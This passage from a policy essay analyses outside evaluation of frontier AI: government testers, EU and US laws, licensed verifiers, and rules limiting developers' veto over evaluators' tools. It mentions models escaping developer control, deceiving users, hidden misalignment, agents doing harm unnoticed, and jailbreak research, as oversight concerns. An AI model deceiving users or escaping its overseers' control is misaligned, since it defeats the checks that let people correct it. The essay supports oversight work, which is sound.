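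Developers also have reasons to be more careful with a government than with METR. A government can prosecute and regulate them, and it will learn a lot by testing. The Congressional Research Service expects participating companies to face more probing questions about their models' architecture, training data and safety testing. It also warns that spies and criminals might target the federal systems that hold the answers.

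The government is also a customer of AI developers. A presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 directs the national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff. The NSA may therefore want to use the same hacking abilities it measures. A developer that lends it a helpful-only model for a test could reasonably insist that the agency use the model only for that test and delete any copies of the results it doesn't need. The public has a different reason to worry, because an intelligence agency that discovers a useful ability may prefer to keep it secret.

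### Political pressure on the American center

In September, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", and the center is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. In November, the Associated Press reported that officials at the center had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office (*Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026, carried by ABC News). Its sources were two former government officials who spoke anonymously to protect current staff.

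It fits an earlier Reuters report from October, *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cited a story in *The Information* that three senior officials from the center would move to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, who directs the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department.

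Cairncross's office asked companies to keep models from the British and refused to release documents about the testing framework. If the plan goes ahead, that one political office will have influence over the order in which governments test a model, the work of the American testers and what the public learns about the rules.

The center already had unstable leadership and a small budget. Its director lost the job within days of being hired in April, and the replacement resigned after a few months. The head of NIST now runs it as acting director. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget and a seventh of what METR recently raised in six months. At list prices, ARC Prize's twelve runs of GPT-6 Astra on one set of puzzles would cost 3.6% of the center's annual budget.

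The center has also stopped publishing its research. Members of Congress began asking in August why its reports on AI systems had disappeared. OpenAI, whose models it tests, had already asked policymakers to give the center more money and support, which suggests that at least one developer doesn't want it to be weak.

Critics of the new arrangement fear that the White House could alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the center more prominence and money. Nobody has shown that a finding was altered, and the move reported in October can't explain why reports were already missing in August. But by then Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the center, so political influence may have started before the move.

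The president has always been able to influence the center, because it belongs to the Commerce Department, which a member of his cabinet runs. The Associated Press compares it with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which crash-tests cars, publishes the data and sets safety standards. That agency also belongs to a department run by a cabinet member. Its example suggests that a government tester can answer to politicians and still inform the public, as long as publishing results is an established part of its job. Publishing is not an established part of the AI center's job, so an official who disliked a finding could withhold it.

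### Should governments choose the tools?

The case for letting governments choose the tools is strongest where a test depends on classified knowledge. Thurnherr and colleagues recommend a larger government role in such tests, and probably no one else could judge whether a model would help someone build a nuclear weapon. A government also has no product to launch, so it has less reason than a developer to prefer a weak tool to a strong one that might delay a release.

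A government's interests are harder to predict than a developer's. A developer nearly always benefits when a safety test finds little danger, so readers know which way to adjust for its bias. An administration that wants American companies to beat Chinese ones may also prefer reassuring results, but the same administration may prefer alarming results about a company it is quarrelling with. It could choose tools that favor the results it wants, and readers wouldn't know which way to adjust.

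Under voluntary agreements, political influence adds to the developer's influence rather than replacing it. Suppose a tester's findings would embarrass both the company and the White House. If each would allow 60% of such findings to become public, and they decide independently, only 36% will become public. A law that gave the government access without the developer's consent would raise the figure to 60%, because only the White House could then block them.

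A second tester could help more. If the American and British institutes both made the finding, and each had a separate 60% chance of publishing it, the public would hear about it 84% of the time. The percentages are invented, and two friendly governments would not decide entirely independently. Still, when two governments test separately, one can publish what the other withholds, and that protection is lost if one of them can decide whether the other gets the model. This is why the September request mattered even though it was brief.

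Hatheway would go further and fund a network of research institutes at universities and nonprofits, outside both the industry and the intelligence agencies. The institutes could study subjects that national security officials tend to neglect, such as privacy, and publish their methods and results. But they would have even less power than the British institute to obtain an unreleased model, and would have to ask the developer unless the law gave them access.

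## Laws and codes that require outside evaluation

Developers are losing the freedom to refuse all outside evaluation. Illinois now requires audits, the EU has given itself the power to test models, and Congress is considering a law stricter than either. But a law can require an evaluation and still let the company hire the evaluator, influence the method and decide what to publish. How much veto power developers keep depends on these details and on whether refusing is worse for them than complying.

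### The EU's Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires companies to test their most capable general-purpose models for systemic risks, such as a model helping someone make biological weapons or escaping human control. The Act doesn't require outside evaluators, but the Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted for the European Commission in 2025, does. Signing the Code is voluntary, and according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), a company can show that it complies with the Act by other methods. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, but Meta refused.

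Appendix 3.5 to the safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) requires a company that signs the code to have independent external evaluators test its model, in addition to testing it internally. The company chooses the evaluators, who must have relevant expertise and good security and agree to protect commercial secrets. It must then justify its choice to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules.

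The Code allows two exceptions. A company can skip outside evaluation if its model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the Code's process. The company makes that comparison itself, largely from benchmark scores and similarities in design, so a weak harness could make a new model look no more dangerous than an old one. A company is also excused if it looked early for a qualified evaluator and couldn't find one, for example after a public call lasting 20 business days. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The second exception is reasonable in such a small field, but good evaluators might not apply to a company that insists on being able to block publication.

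Appendix 3.4 of the Code covers access. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists activations, gradients, chains of thought and the versions of the model with the fewest safeguards among its examples of adequate access. No company in the institute's comparison reported giving that much. But the Code requires a company to provide such access only where it is "appropriate", and Charnock and colleagues criticize the Code for not defining that word. Their three access levels are an attempt to fill that gap. The company may also take its model's security into account, which gives it a defensible reason to offer less access.

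The Code is stricter about evaluators' confidentiality. A company may not store or analyse the inputs or outputs of an evaluator's test runs without the evaluator's express permission. An evaluator running dangerous hacking tests should probably still give limited permission, in case someone needs to investigate an accident.

### What the AI Office can demand

Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself, either to check compliance when a company's documents aren't enough or to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a warning from the Act's scientific panel. It can appoint independent experts to do the work. It can also demand access through an API or by "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code", so a company can't limit evaluators to a chat interface.

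The European Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for failing to provide access to its model for evaluation. It can also restrict the model's availability on the European market or order the company to withdraw it.

These enforcement powers began only on August 2, 2026. The Act mainly regulates models that companies place on the European market, so the AI Office may be unable to use the powers on a model that a company uses only internally or hasn't yet released. The office also needs people who can use the access it gets.

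### What happened when platforms hired their own auditors

The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, already requires the largest services to arrange their own audits. Under Article 37, services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, such as Facebook and TikTok, must pay for an independent audit of their compliance at least once a year.

The platform chooses the auditor, but the auditor can't have sold it other services related to the audited matters in the 12 months before the audit, and can't sell it any in the 12 months after. The auditor also can't do these audits for the same platform for more than ten years in a row or accept a fee that depends on the result. The platform must give the auditor access to its data and premises, and may not hamper or unduly influence the work. The platform can remove confidential material from the published report, but regulators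 get the full version. The maximum fine for breaking these rules is 6% of worldwide turnover.

The first DSA audit reports came out in late 2024, and several platforms received negative overall opinions from auditors they were paying. But *Shortcomings of the First DSA Audits* (Holznagel, 2025) criticised auditors for letting platforms set many of the benchmarks and for avoiding conclusions on duties that the Commission was already investigating.

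The problem with benchmarks is the more important one for AI. The Digital Services Act contains vague duties, such as handling complaints in a "timely" way, and somebody has to decide what counts as timely. If the platform decides, an honest auditor can still reach the answer the platform wanted. AI safety has even fewer agreed standards, so an AI auditor would be more tempted to borrow the developer's. The conditions on fees and other business don't help with this, because an auditor with no financial conflict still needs a standard to measure against.

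Not commenting on open investigations is easier to understand, since an auditor would rather not contradict a regulator. But it left readers without an independent opinion on some of the conduct they had most reason to worry about.

### Illinois, California and New York

In July 2026, Illinois became the first American state to require outside audits of frontier developers. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) explains that the developer itself must hire an independent third party each year to audit its compliance. The law, SB 315, takes effect in January 2027, but Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the audits don't start until January 2028.

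LegiScan's summary, *IL SB0315* (2026), says the law sets rules on the auditor's access and on reporting, keeping and publishing the results. A developer covered by the law must have an audit, but it can avoid a particular auditor by hiring another. The state attorney general can seek up to $3 million per violation, according to Particle News' *Illinois Passes SB315 Requiring Annual Third-Party Audits for Frontier AI*, and private citizens can't sue.

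The audit checks whether a company follows its own safety framework, the published document that describes how it manages catastrophic risks, so the company has a lot of influence over the test. If the company promises white-box testing by two outside groups before each release, an auditor can easily check whether that testing happened. If it promises to "seek external input where appropriate", it can hardly fail. A company that makes specific promises therefore runs a greater risk of a bad audit than one that makes vague promises. However, the law requires the framework to cover certain subjects, including third-party evaluations, and any vague answers will be public.

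California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act leave more to the developer. Both require developers to assess and disclose their own risks, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026). Under SB 53, a large developer must explain how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risk and, when it releases a model, disclose how much outside evaluators were involved. A developer that used none could apparently comply by saying so. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed the requirement to address opposition, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 53 APCP Analysis* (2025).

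In 2026, California added two laws about AI auditors. *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, describes SB 813 as creating a voluntary framework for independent verification organisations (IVOs), which must have suitable expertise, use credible methods and be independent of the companies they assess. AB 1405 sets up a state registry and bars anyone unregistered from offering AI audits. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* reports that Virginia has ordered a study of how to license such organisations. None of these measures requires developers to hire an outside evaluator, but they could increase the supply of qualified ones, which over time would make it harder for a developer to claim that none was available.

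### The FRONTIER Act

The most demanding American proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three sponsors from each party and shows the bill pending in committee.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) includes an annual audit requirement much like the one in Illinois. It applies to developers that have spent at least $1 billion on AI, and taken in more than $50 million, over three years. The developer hires the auditor, neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the findings. The auditor gets access to the records, staff and systems it reasonably needs. But the developer can restrict note-taking and copying, and can require the auditor to read documents on the developer's premises.

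Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period would also need a licensed IVO. The IVO would judge whether the company's framework and safeguards are good enough, including for models the company uses only internally. It could find a company's promises inadequate even if the company keeps them.

The licensing process limits developers' veto over tools. To get a license, a verifier must send the Commerce Department a plan that names its benchmarks, technologies and methods. The department must find the plan adequate and the verifier independent of the AI industry. A verifier loses its license if it departs from the plan in a way that seriously impairs its work, so it would have good reason to refuse a client's request to drop an approved tool.

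The developer must provide unredacted material and access to staff and systems on request. It can impose security rules only if they are "narrowly tailored" to protect trade secrets and confidential business information. The verifier's report must describe any material limit on access. At least every six months, the verifier sends a report to the government and the developer at the same time, so a developer couldn't hide a bad report or leave without anyone noticing.

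The developer would still publish the report and could redact it to protect trade secrets, security, public safety or personal information. But if the Commerce Department, the US attorney general or a participating state attorney general thinks a redaction is too broad, the department can read the full text and must rule within 30 days. Under Anthropic's October terms with METR, by contrast, the company makes the final decision on redactions. One gap in the bill's procedure is that neither the verifier nor a member of the public can start a review.

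A developer that refuses access could pay up to $1 million for each day the violation continues, and a court could order it to comply. For a company that just meets the $5 billion threshold, $1 million is about 7% of a day's revenue. For one with $50 billion a year, it is less than 1%, so the court order would probably matter more than the fine.

The bill's main weakness is that developers still choose their verifiers, and nothing in the verification section stops them from replacing a strict one. Gujarat's polluting plants also chose their auditors from an approved list, with poor results. FRONTIER has two protections that Gujarat's old system lacked. The department can order an extra assessment to reproduce a verifier's findings, and it must revoke a verifier's license if models the verifier approved turn out to be inadequately safe, unless the verifier had warned about the problem. Both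 protections depend on an official being willing to act. The bill also shields verifiers from nearly all lawsuits over catastrophes, which might attract more of them but gives them one less reason to be careful.

The commerce secretary would appoint that official, a new under secretary for AI security. The bill's predecessor, a June draft called the Great American AI Act, put the director of the government's AI testing center in charge of licensing, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). In either version, the political pressures on the government's own testers could also affect who gets a license.

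The bill's scope is also a problem. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and the under secretary can raise this threshold but not lower it. Bucknall and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed for a given ability halves every eight months. At that rate, a developer could match a newly covered model two years later with an eighth of the computing power, and the bill would not cover the later model. The threshold of 10²⁵ that Anthropic proposed in June would still cover it (Quartz, 2026).

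### Supporters and critics of licensed verifiers

The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill, argues that licensing verifiers is better than writing detailed technical standards into law because it lets methods change as models do. Fathom, which campaigns for independent verification, hopes for a competitive marketplace. OpenAI endorsed the proposal in September, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

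Flexibility is valuable because a harness can be out of date within months, but somebody still has to decide whether a company is safe enough. FRONTIER defines "safe enough" as a model's expected benefits outweighing its catastrophic risk, and evaluators can't yet measure either reliably. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) similarly objected that the audits in OpenAI's blueprint for a federal law relied on methods that don't exist yet. Licensed verifiers might develop those methods, but until they do, much of their work will rest on judgment.

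Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, calls the bill a meaningful step but says it lacks truly independent verification and records made as events happen. The bill does require developers and verifiers to keep their reports and supporting material for five years. This preserves the evidence a verifier collected, but it doesn't guarantee that the developer recorded a worrying test result when it first appeared.

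The fiercest dispute is over state law. FRONTIER would stop states from imposing their own substantive duties on developers in several areas, including third-party audits, so it could cancel the Illinois audits before the first one happens. California's voluntary scheme for verifiers might survive, since it imposes no duty on developers. Brad Carson, who heads Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call that the similar provision in the June draft was a "generational mistake" that would turn a minimum standard into a maximum. For the largest developers, losing the Illinois audit in exchange for a licensed verifier would probably be a good trade, but a bad one if Congress later weakened the federal scheme and the states could no longer act.

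### Anthropic's draft

Anthropic offered Congress an alternative, which *Politico* published in October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and assess companies periodically. Companies could pay their evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the results. An evaluator that found an imminent danger, such as a model escaping its developer's control, would have 72 hours to report it.

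But evaluators would not need a license. Hashim (2026) points out in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that they could certify themselves and that the department could never set standards for them. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI predicted that evaluators would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". The evidence from Gujarat and bond ratings supports his prediction.

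An evaluator's warning would also carry little weight, because to stop a model the government would have to persuade a federal court, which would decide "without deference" to either the department or the evaluators. Hashim does consider the draft better than FRONTIER on company security, models that escape containment, and automated AI research.

*Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length a reply to the critics from Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs. Cimino said the draft translated the company's published proposals for a few congressional offices and did not cover everything it wants. He argued that the power to halt a model is substantial and needs a check against abuse, but accepted that the standard of proof can't be so high that nobody ever uses the power. He also said Anthropic would revise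 the draft to make clearer that states keep a role in setting standards for independent evaluators.

That revision would partly answer Bullock if some state set strict standards. Cimino's point about abuse is also fair, given how the White House has treated Anthropic. But it concerns the power to block a model, and it isn't a reason to keep the department from checking whether an evaluator is competent. Mowshowitz replies that an evaluator picked by the company would probably be the government's only source of information inside it. If so, the case for licensing is stronger under Anthropic's draft than under a system with government inspectors.

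Congress may pass neither version. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) reported in September that senators from both parties were negotiating a separate AI safety bill.

### Who keeps which choice

The last column below shows the largest fine for a company with $50 billion in annual revenue.

| Instrument | Who picks the evaluator | Who decides the tests and tools | Largest fine for refusing |
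|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Developer, which must justify its choice | Evaluator, within the access the developer considers appropriate | None for declining to sign, but the AI Act still applies |
| EU AI Office's own evaluations | AI Office | AI Office | $1.5 billion |
| Digital Services Act audits | Platform | Auditor, often with the platform's benchmarks | $3 billion |
| Illinois SB 315, from 2028 | Developer | Auditor, measuring against the developer's framework | $3 million per violation |
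| California SB 53 and New York RAISE Act | Developer, if it wants one | Developer | None, unless it had promised an evaluation |
| FRONTIER Act, annual audit | Developer | Auditor, measuring against the developer's framework | $1 million a day |
| FRONTIER Act, licensed verifier | Developer, from licensed organisations | Verifier, using methods the government approved | $1 million a day |

The AI Office's own evaluations are the only ones in which the company chooses neither the evaluator nor the tools. Illinois requires an audit, but the developer hires the auditor and writes the framework used in the audit. The maximum fine is about half an hour's revenue for a company of this size. FRONTIER's licensed verifiers would take away much of the developer's control over tools, but the developer would still choose which verifier to hire. Anthropic's draft would require an evaluation but give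 the government no say in who is qualified to conduct it or how they do so.

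## Rules that would limit a developer's veto

A law can require an evaluation without settling what happens when the developer objects to a particular tool. Researchers, evaluators and campaigners have made proposals that amount to six rules for this situation. Few of them were writing about tools, so some of the rules extend ideas they applied to something else, such as redactions.

A good rule would stop a developer from removing the tool most likely to find a problem. It would also protect real secrets, let someone reject a broken test, and work in the few weeks before a release.

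### Refusal only on listed grounds

The AI Evaluator Forum's September 2026 open letter would let companies redact findings only to protect critical interests in intellectual property, customers' sensitive information, individual privacy, security and public safety. The redaction process would also have a time limit. The letter has more than 200 signatories, according to Transluce's *Governance* page.

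A rule about tools could use the same list, requiring the developer to name one of the five grounds and explain how the tool threatens it. The signatories already want protection for evaluators from retaliation for choosing reasonable methods, and funding that would continue after an unflattering report.

This rule would stop developers from refusing a tool without giving a reason, but they could still interpret an accepted reason too broadly. For example, almost any tool that reads a model's activations has something to do with intellectual property. The word "critical" helps only if someone other than the developer interprets it. Anthropic's redaction terms have the same weakness.

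The list also gives no ground for vetoing a broken test. If a harness discarded the model's reasoning after every move, as the one for ARC-AGI-3 did, the developer would have to let the test run. Such faults are likely to become more common. As OpenAI points out in its advice on outside evaluations, models now use tools and keep track of information over many steps, so a test has more parts that can fail.

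Adding "the test is faulty" as a sixth ground would solve this problem but create a worse one, because a developer could find a fault in any test. It would be safer to let the developer criticize the test and propose a corrected version, but not to block the original. The Frontier Model Forum, the companies' own industry body, has accepted something close to this. Its *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes one type of assessment in which outsiders use methods "developed and selected at the discretion of the assessor". But the document lets the developer decide the timing and depth of the work, so the assessor might choose a method and then be unable to use it.

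### A neutral ruling with a deadline

The most detailed plan for outside scrutiny comes from Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, whose authors include staff of evaluation organisations, universities and think tanks. They want auditors to set their own metrics and criteria, and companies to have a structured chance to correct factual errors without undue influence on the conclusions. They stop short of proposing a tribunal. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from a research centre on AI governance, recommends clear escalation mechanisms. Together with the neutral intermediary that Bucknall and colleagues suggested, these ideas could produce a procedure like this one:

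1. The evaluator lists its tools at least a week before its access to the model begins.
2. The developer has two working days to object. It must give its reason and evidence, and offer another way to answer the same question.
3. An expert whom neither side can dismiss rules within three working days.
4. If the ruling is late, the tool runs when the objection concerns its quality and waits when the objection concerns a secret. Any days the evaluator loses are added to its access period.

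The exact deadlines are illustrative, but they have to be about this short. The FRONTIER Act allows 30 days for ruling on a redaction, which would be too long because METR usually has access to a new model for only ten working days.

The fourth step matters because one side will usually benefit from delay. If a late ruling always blocked the tool, the developer could win by sending the expert too much to read in time. If a late ruling always let the tool run, a secret might leak before anyone had considered the objection. Nobody can undo a leak, whereas an evaluator can discard the result of a bad test.

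The expert would sometimes be wrong, but the rule would still work despite a fair number of mistakes. In the earlier example with three tools, losing the best one cut the chance of catching a hazard from 81% to 52%. If the developer always challenged that tool and the expert wrongly agreed one time in five, the chance would average 75%.

The expert would also need a way to decide which tools are relevant. Apollo Research proposes building embedded evaluations around verifying or falsifying the developer's safety claims. The expert could therefore treat a tool as relevant if it could show that one of those claims is false. A developer that can't permit the tool could withdraw the claim instead.

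### An accredited pool and a common fund

Brundage and colleagues propose that evaluators earn accreditation, with several tiers and separate endorsements for specialties. A nonprofit "auditor of auditors," modeled on the body that inspects American accounting firms, could revoke accreditation. The government would give final approval to the nonprofit's standards.

The paper's proposed conflict-of-interest rules include mandatory disclosure of financial relationships and standard terms of engagement, so that companies can't shop around for a favorable auditor. People moving between AI companies and auditors would have to wait out a cooling-off period. The paper says only that alternatives to payment by the audited company need urgent exploration.

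Other proposals go further on funding. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a single institution to handle accreditation, funding and independence. Tech Policy Press's *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* would have frontier companies pay into a shared fund, with the Frontier Model Forum convening its founding members and providing the first money. That would be a quick way to start, but the Forum is the companies' own industry body, so it shouldn't then decide who gets the grants. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* recommends that no evaluator depend on any single funder and that companies hold no board seats.

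An accreditation body could base its independence rules on AEF-1, *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*, a standard and checklist from December 2025. The forum counts METR's report on its four-company pilot, a mental health evaluation by Transluce and SecureBio's principles among the early uses. Adoption is voluntary, so a developer that dislikes the conditions can look for an evaluator that doesn't insist on them. Accreditation would remove that option if every evaluator in the pool had to follow the standard.

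AEF-1 would need some changes first. Besides the gaps on recent jobs and rival companies, Bak-Coleman thinks it is too lenient about ties between family, friends and colleagues, and objects that an evaluator's donors can have undisclosed stakes in AI companies. In his hypothetical example, a brother and sister start an AI company with their father as an investor. The brother gives his shares to his sister, leaves, and starts an evaluator that their father's charity funds. While he is evaluating the company, she offers him a job at four times his salary.

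A cooling-off period would probably keep the brother away from that evaluation, and a common fund would replace the father's money. Random assignment would also remove his worry about being invited back. The Gujarat experiment provides stronger evidence for this combination than there is for any of the other rules. But a developer could accept the assigned evaluator and still refuse its best tool. The pool helps only indirectly, by making an evaluator less afraid of losing its next job and so more likely to insist on the tool.

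### Publication of every refusal

In October 2026, METR proposed three investigations it could carry out with a developer. One would examine incidents inside the company and whether training might be hiding signs of worse misalignment. Another would examine whether the company's own AI agents could do serious harm without anyone catching them. The last would measure how much AI is speeding up the company's progress. Under the proposal, a developer may withhold access as long as METR can say how this affects its findings.

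Apollo has obtained a similar right. Six of its staff will work inside OpenAI for four months, and according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), OpenAI has agreed to let them publicly explain the conditions and limitations of their work. Apollo calls this "meta-transparency".

A general rule would require every report to list what the evaluator asked for and didn't get, the developer's reason, and the effect on the conclusions. This would add almost no expense and no delay. The developer could keep its secrets, and it could still refuse a broken test if it explained why.

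Disclosure also leaves the developer its veto, so it works only if readers draw the right conclusion from a refusal. Suppose one model in ten has a serious hazard, and developers refuse the best tool for 60% of hazardous models and, for legitimate reasons, 10% of safe ones. A refusal should then raise a reader's estimate of the probability of a hazard from 10% to 40%. If developers refused the tool for 40% of safe models, the estimate would rise only to 14%, and refusing would carry little stigma. Disclosure therefore works better alongside a list of permitted grounds for refusal, which should make innocent refusals rarer.

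The evaluator may also be unable to tell what a missing tool would have found, such as whether seeing the model's activations would have changed its conclusion. In that case, it should limit its conclusion to what it could examine. An evaluator could also get everything on its list and still be unable to answer the question. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) raises this problem, asking how to make sure that the access companies promised in September leads to useful results.

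### Premises where a disputed tool can run

If a developer objects to a tool only because it might leak a secret, the tool could run somewhere that prevents leaks. The Federation of American Scientists proposed using federally funded research centers as assessors. These centers already have secure facilities and technical staff, so they could also host disputed tools. The evaluator would bring the tool, the developer would connect it to the model, and only results that both had agreed to release would leave the center.

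Brundage and colleagues suggest two simpler arrangements. A few members of the audit team could see the most sensitive material at the company's offices under a strict nondisclosure agreement, or an AI system could summarize material that the company can't share directly. The summaries would save time, but a developer that chose its own model to write them could soften the findings before an evaluator saw them.

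Protected premises would make it hard for a developer to use secrecy as a pretext for a veto, but they would not fix a broken test. They would also have to be ready in advance. Moving a frontier model onto unfamiliar computers could take longer than the evaluation, so the model would probably stay on the developer's machines. The evaluator would then have to trust that it was connected to the right version of the model, a problem that secure enclaves might eventually solve. The federation accepts that an extra assessor adds time and cost, but considers this manageable.

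### Protection for people who test without permission

A safe harbor is a promise not to punish people for testing a system in good faith. *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025), a policy brief from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, argues for one. It reviewed the policies of seven major developers and found that none offered comprehensive protection for outside research. The terms of service didn't allow researchers to jailbreak ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, even to assess threats to national security. Researchers who tried risked losing their accounts or facing legal action.

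Many of these companies promised the White House in July 2023 to encourage outsiders to find and report problems. By March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates had signed a letter asking for a safe harbor. People who look for security flaws in ordinary software already have similar protection from company promises and the US Department of Justice.

Brundage and colleagues would protect only testers who follow established best practices, and they want to avoid a gap in liability. Those limits are sensible after the incidents of 2026, because someone whose AI agent breaks into a stranger's website shouldn't escape responsibility by calling it research.

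For a released model, a safe harbor would remove the developer's power to punish someone for using an unwelcome tool. The developer's secrets would be about as safe as before, since testers see only what customers see. Nobody could stop a bad test from being published, but other researchers could rerun it and point out its mistakes. A safe harbor can't give testers a helpful-only model or early access, so it would do little before a release.

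### How the rules compare

| Rule | Stops a developer removing the best tool? | Protects real secrets? | Lets someone reject a broken test? | Works within weeks? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listed grounds | Partly, since a developer can stretch a ground | Yes | No, unless the list covers faulty tests | Yes |
| Neutral ruling | Usually | Yes, if the tool waits while the expert considers a secrecy claim | Yes | Only with a standing expert and short deadlines |
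| Accredited pool and common fund | Only indirectly | Yes, if accreditation covers security | No | Yes, once the pool exists |
| Published refusals | No, but refusing has a cost | Yes | Yes, the developer can refuse and explain | Yes |
| Protected premises | Yes, if secrecy is the only objection | Mostly | No | Only if the premises are ready |
| Safe harbor | Yes, for released models | Yes | No, but others can rerun the test | No, it applies after release |

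The neutral ruling does best on the first three questions but is the hardest to fit into a release schedule. Publishing refusals is much easier to fit in, and the following example shows what the extra steps of a ruling would add.

### A dispute over a rival's grader

Suppose an evaluator has ten working days to test how often an unreleased model deceives users. The tests will produce 3,000 transcripts, including the model's raw chain of thought. The evaluator wants to grade them with a model made by the developer's main rival. The developer objects that the transcripts would show the rival how its model reasons.

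The evaluator has already compared two graders on 100 transcripts from an older public model, each containing a planted deception. The rival's model found 90 of the deceptions, and the best open-weight model found 70.

**With a neutral ruling**, the evaluator lists the rival's grader a week before the test. The developer objects within two days and proposes the open-weight grader instead. The expert first accepts that the developer has a real secret to protect.

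The expert must then decide whether the alternative is good enough. If 30 of the 3,000 transcripts contain deception, the rival's grader would find about 27 and the open-weight grader about 21. Either result would show that the model deceives users, and the evaluator could divide 21 by 0.7 to estimate the true number. This correction works only if the real deceptions are about as hard to spot as the planted ones, which they may not be.

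The difference between the graders matters more when deception is very rare. If only two transcripts contained deception, the rival's grader would miss both about 1% of the time and the open-weight grader about 9% of the time, assuming misses are independent. The expert could reasonably uphold the objection if the developer paid for people to read a sample of the transcripts that the open-weight grader passed, and if the evaluator could send the answers and actions, without the chain of thought, to the rival's grader after the model's release. The ruling would take five working days, which would not count against the evaluator's access.

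However, the expert couldn't force the rival to help if the rival decided that its terms of service ruled out grading a competitor's model. The safe harbor in the Stanford brief wouldn't solve this, because it protects people who test a company's own model. The rival would also have to promise to protect people who use its model to test another company's.

**If refusals must be published**, the developer refuses, and the evaluator uses the open-weight grader. The evaluator's report gives the developer's reason, the scores of 90 and 70, and a warning that the evaluator may have missed rare deception. Readers learn nearly as much as they would after a ruling, and no one needs an expert. The developer shouldn't suffer much for refusing, because its reason was good.

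The outcomes differ if the developer is less reasonable. Suppose it also rejects the open-weight grader because it won't let any transcript leave its servers, and it will accept only its own model as the grader. An expert could order the developer to let the open-weight grader run on its servers, which would meet the stated concern. If the only rule were that refusals must be published, the evaluator could accept the developer's grader or report that it has no reliable finding on deception. The public would learn about the refusal but not whether the model deceives people.

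### Objections and replies

**There are too few evaluators.** The Frontier Model Forum acknowledged in 2025 that few organisations could do rigorous and secure assessments. A statement in Haggstrom's *The situation we are in* describes METR and other independent groups as "woefully under-resourced" and struggling to run all the evaluations that companies and governments request. The neutral ruling would worsen the shortage, because most people qualified to judge a dispute about graders also run evaluations.

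This is a strong objection to assigning evaluators at random, which needs a large pool, but a weak one to listing the grounds for a veto or publishing refusals, which need no new evaluators. Brundage and colleagues suggest that organisations lacking some of the necessary expertise could subcontract or form consortia. A common fund would also help to train more people, but that would take time. Until then, a few retired engineers or academics might make better arbiters than active evaluators, who could soon deal with the same developer in a different role.

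**The rules would delay releases.** A week's delay can be expensive for a company whose rival is about to launch, and some disputes would take longer than planned. But much of the time pressure comes from leaving outside evaluation until the last days before a release. GovAI recommends continuous assessment, with detailed reports at least every quarter. If evaluators already work inside the company, they can settle which graders and probes they may use months before a model is ready. They would still face unexpected objections during the final tests, but probably fewer.

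**Accreditation would protect the organisations that already dominate the field.** Transluce founded and chairs the forum that wrote AEF-1, and staff of METR, Apollo and Transluce helped write the auditing paper. All three organisations would probably get accreditation early. That doesn't make their proposals wrong, since people who do evaluations know best what the work requires, but established evaluators could come to treat their own habits as the minimum standard.

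The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a poorly built assessment system might do more to protect AI companies than people. It cites a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools but seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behavior much. Under similarly narrow rules, an AI company could pass an audit and advertise the result.

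Cotra describes a lack of settled evaluation methods, which is a good reason not to accredit particular methods yet. An accreditation body could still check evaluators' security, finances and technical competence while letting them choose their own tools. A safe harbor would let new evaluators build a reputation by testing public models before they apply for accreditation.

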